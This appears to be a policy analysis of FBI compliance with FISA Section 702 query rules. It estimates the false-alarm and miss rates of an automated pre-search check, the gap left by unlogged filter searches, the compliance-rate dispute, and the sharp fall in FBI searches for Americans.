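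About one in five stopped searches would be a real violation. In general, if *p* is the share of searches that break a rule, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of stopped searches that are real violations is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising the catch rate to 100 percent would increase the share of flagged searches that are violations only from 20 to 22 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1.3 percent would increase it to about half. When violations are this rare, a designer gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching more violations.

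The 5 percent figure is an average across very different tests. Lookups should rarely stop a search that meets the query standard, though they sometimes will. The FBI's auditors found a number of searches that met the standard even though the user had left out an approved limiter. A lookup would have stopped these, and the user could have added the limiter and rerun the search within a minute.

False alarms from a legal judgment take longer to resolve because an attorney has to read the case. Once lookups had removed the simpler violations, these false alarms would make up nearly all of a model's flags.

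The workload would still be manageable at the current volume. The 448 false alarms come to fewer than two per working day across the whole FBI. At half an hour each, they would take one attorney less than six weeks a year. At the FBI's 2021 volume of almost three million search terms, the same false alarm rate would produce about 148,000. An AI agent allowed to search freely could bring that volume back, and the FBI would then need far more attorneys or a check with a much lower false alarm rate.

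### Why nobody can compute the true miss rate

Lookups alone would miss 21 of the 127 violations, or 17 percent. The true miss rate would be a share of all the violations that year, including those that no log recorded. The participants filter, whose uses were not logged, ran for about ten of the audit's twelve months, and each use of it to pick out an American was probably a violation.

If *u* is the number of such violations, the miss rate is (21 + *u*) / (127 + *u*). At least 1,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data that year. If one in ten of them clicked on one American, that would add 150 violations, more than the audit found in total, and raise the miss rate from 17 to 62 percent. If all 1,500 did so once, the rate would be 93 percent. The FBI has no records that could show which of these figures is closest.

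The 9,089 also do not include searches for Americans that users labeled as foreign. NSD found two of these in a random sample of 498 searches labeled as foreign, a rate of 0.4 percent. With only two cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 percent to 1.4 percent.

At the highest rate in that range, about 8,800 searches labeled as foreign would hide 127 violations, the number in the audit, while at the lowest rate about 260,000 searches would. Nineteen FBI units alone ran more than 43,000 such searches a year, so at the highest rate the hidden violations would easily outnumber the audited ones. NSD's larger review of those units found a rate of 0.6 percent, which suggests the true rate is near the middle of the range, but that review covered only selected offices.

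### The dispute over the compliance rate

The 127 violations give a compliance rate of 98.6 percent, and 99.3 percent of the searches met the query standard. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the overall rate at 98.66 percent, which would mean about 122 violations, but the difference hardly matters. They call the current rate the most accurate measure so far because NSD now reads every labeled search.

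Earlier rates came from samples of offices, and in the six months to May 2024 one analyst's mistakes raised the reported violation rate from 1.61 to 5.29 percent. The Board's staff therefore warn against exact comparisons with earlier years, although they conclude that RISAA's reforms appear to be working. Supporters of the program have used the figures to argue for its renewal. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says the staff's findings "make a strong case for reauthorizing the provision".

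*The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, published in Just Security, sets out the Brennan Center's argument that both the number of searches for Americans and the overall compliance rate are unknown because the FBI did not record the filter searches. The annual counts run from December to November, so the gap affects the figures for both 2024 and 2025. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the center's national security program, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2026 that the violation rate seems to have fallen, but with "an enormous caveat" about the unrecorded searches (Goitein, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in 2023, before RISAA, that internal procedures would not fix the problem.

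Both sides accept the 127 violations and the 9,089 searches, but the missing searches could change the compliance rate. If agents had used the filter on Americans 345 times during the audit year, and all those searches broke the approval rule, the overall rate would be 95 percent. With 869 such searches, it would be 90 percent. Since 869 is still fewer than one search per employee, the overall rate could easily be well below 98.6 percent.

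The rate for the query standard is more reliable, because NSD thinks most of the filter searches would have met it. If one in ten of the 869 did not, the share of searches meeting the standard would fall only from 99.3 to 98.4 percent. Provided NSD's estimate is right, the government therefore has good grounds for saying that unjustified searches for Americans have become rare. It has weaker grounds for saying that 98.6 percent of searches follow all the rules.

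The inspector general's review covers a single year, and given the FBI's history, the inspector general would not conclude that the problems are entirely in the past. Many who quote the review make broader claims. EPIC says the still-secret court opinion of March 2026 describes "major compliance problems". The opinion came almost a year after the audit period ended, so it does not contradict the 98.6 percent, but it may show that later rates have a similar gap.

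### The fall in searches for Americans

Compliance improved while the FBI was running far fewer searches. The table shows how many different search terms for U.S. persons the bureau used each year, counted from December to November.

| Year | FBI search terms for U.S. persons | Main changes in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches exclude Section 702 data by default; attorneys approve large batch jobs |
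| 2022 | 119,383 | Higher approval for sensitive searches; annual training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New disciplinary rules; written reason before the search; attorneys approve all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | RISAA; approval for every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

FBI searches of Americans' data fell 99.8 percent from 2021 to 2024. The Russian cyber batch jobs inflated the 2021 figure, but the fall from 2020 is still more than 99 percent. Officials prefer a later starting point, and the fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports a 94 percent drop from 2022 to 2025. The number rose 34 percent in 2025, though ODNI said in its annual transparency report that it had "increased slightly". The FBI disclosed the rise in a letter to Congress, according to The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year*.

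The new default explains much of the early fall, but not the 90 percent fall from 2023 to 2024, because by then it had been in place for more than two years.

The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used about 3,800 search terms for Americans in 2023 and 7,845 in 2024. ODNI attributed most of the increase to the NSA's work on terrorist and cyber threats. These agencies count somewhat differently, but their numbers doubled while the FBI's fell by nine-tenths, so the FBI's drop probably had a cause specific to the FBI rather than a general decline in threats.

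The drop in batch jobs could explain much of the fall in searches, because one job can contain thousands of terms. The FBI approved 62 batch jobs in the year to November 2023 and 13 in the next year, when they averaged about 50 searches each. At that size, the 62 earlier jobs would have held about 3,100 searches, a small part of the fall of 51,576. To explain half the fall, they would have needed to average more than 400. That remains possible, because the FBI could not give the Board's staff the number of batch searches for earlier years.

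### Are agents avoiding lawful searches?

Officials who oversee the searches suggest a less welcome explanation, that employees are avoiding searches they should run. Many searches find nothing, and witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that some employees, given the paperwork and audits, decide that the "juice is not worth the squeeze".

Witnesses also mentioned fear of discipline. Since June 2023, an FBI employee who negligently runs an improper search loses access to FISA data until completing new training, including a one-to-one session with an attorney. After a second case within two years, the employee must also attend an NSD review and, for two weeks to a year, get an attorney's approval for every search. A third case leads to a full review of whether the employee should keep access.

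The FBI rarely imposes these penalties, and no employee has had a second finding of negligence. But it can suspend an employee's access while it investigates, and several witnesses said some cases took months. For an agent deciding whether to run a search, the prospect of a long investigation may matter more than the small chance of being found negligent.

The evidence that fear is holding agents back is thin. Neither the FBI, NSD, nor the inspector general has analyzed the causes of the decline. The inspector general interviewed 26 people, and none of those who run searches said they were personally reluctant, though they had heard about reluctance from colleagues. Some said answering auditors' questions was not much of a burden. The inspector general's review gives no example of a threat the FBI missed because someone decided against a search.

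The rise in 2025 is also inconclusive. The FBI's crime-only searches rose from about 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. If the bureau's total includes them, they could account for up to half of the overall increase. That share would reflect prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence more than any new confidence among agents.

A lower count may also overstate the gain in privacy. The Justice Department told the Board's staff it had heard that FBI employees may be reading through collected messages by hand instead of searching them. An agent who reads a target's whole mailbox to find one American's emails also sees everyone else's messages. In April 2024, the FISC took the "striking" decline as a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. NSD noticed the participants filter four months later, and nobody can tell how many agents were using it to click on names instead of typing them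 as searches.

Goitein argues that a warrant requirement should reduce over-caution, because an agent whose application was too weak would have it refused rather than be punished. The requirement may reduce the fear of punishment, but it would not help with the paperwork, because a warrant application takes more work than the FBI's current form. The Brennan Center estimates from government statistics that letting the FBI first check for contact with a target would remove 62 to 98 percent of the applications.

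An automated check could reduce the fear or increase it. The typing errors and missing limiters account for 50 of the 127 violations, and software that caught them before the search would spare those employees a report to the FISC and a possible investigation. In one office where attorneys approve every search, staff told the inspector general that they appreciated the "top cover" the approvals gave them. A record that the software had allowed a search might give the same reassurance.

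A check that often stopped lawful searches would probably discourage users from running them. The 448 false alarms in the example would mostly delay searches, but some users would give up, and others would stop trying. Even a small change in behavior could prevent more lawful searches than the false alarms delay. If only 1 percent of the search terms that disappeared between 2023 and 2024 would have been lawful and useful, the FBI lost about 516 of them. To measure this effect, the software could record every search that a user drafts and then abandons after a warning, and an attorney could review a sample to judge how many the users should have run.
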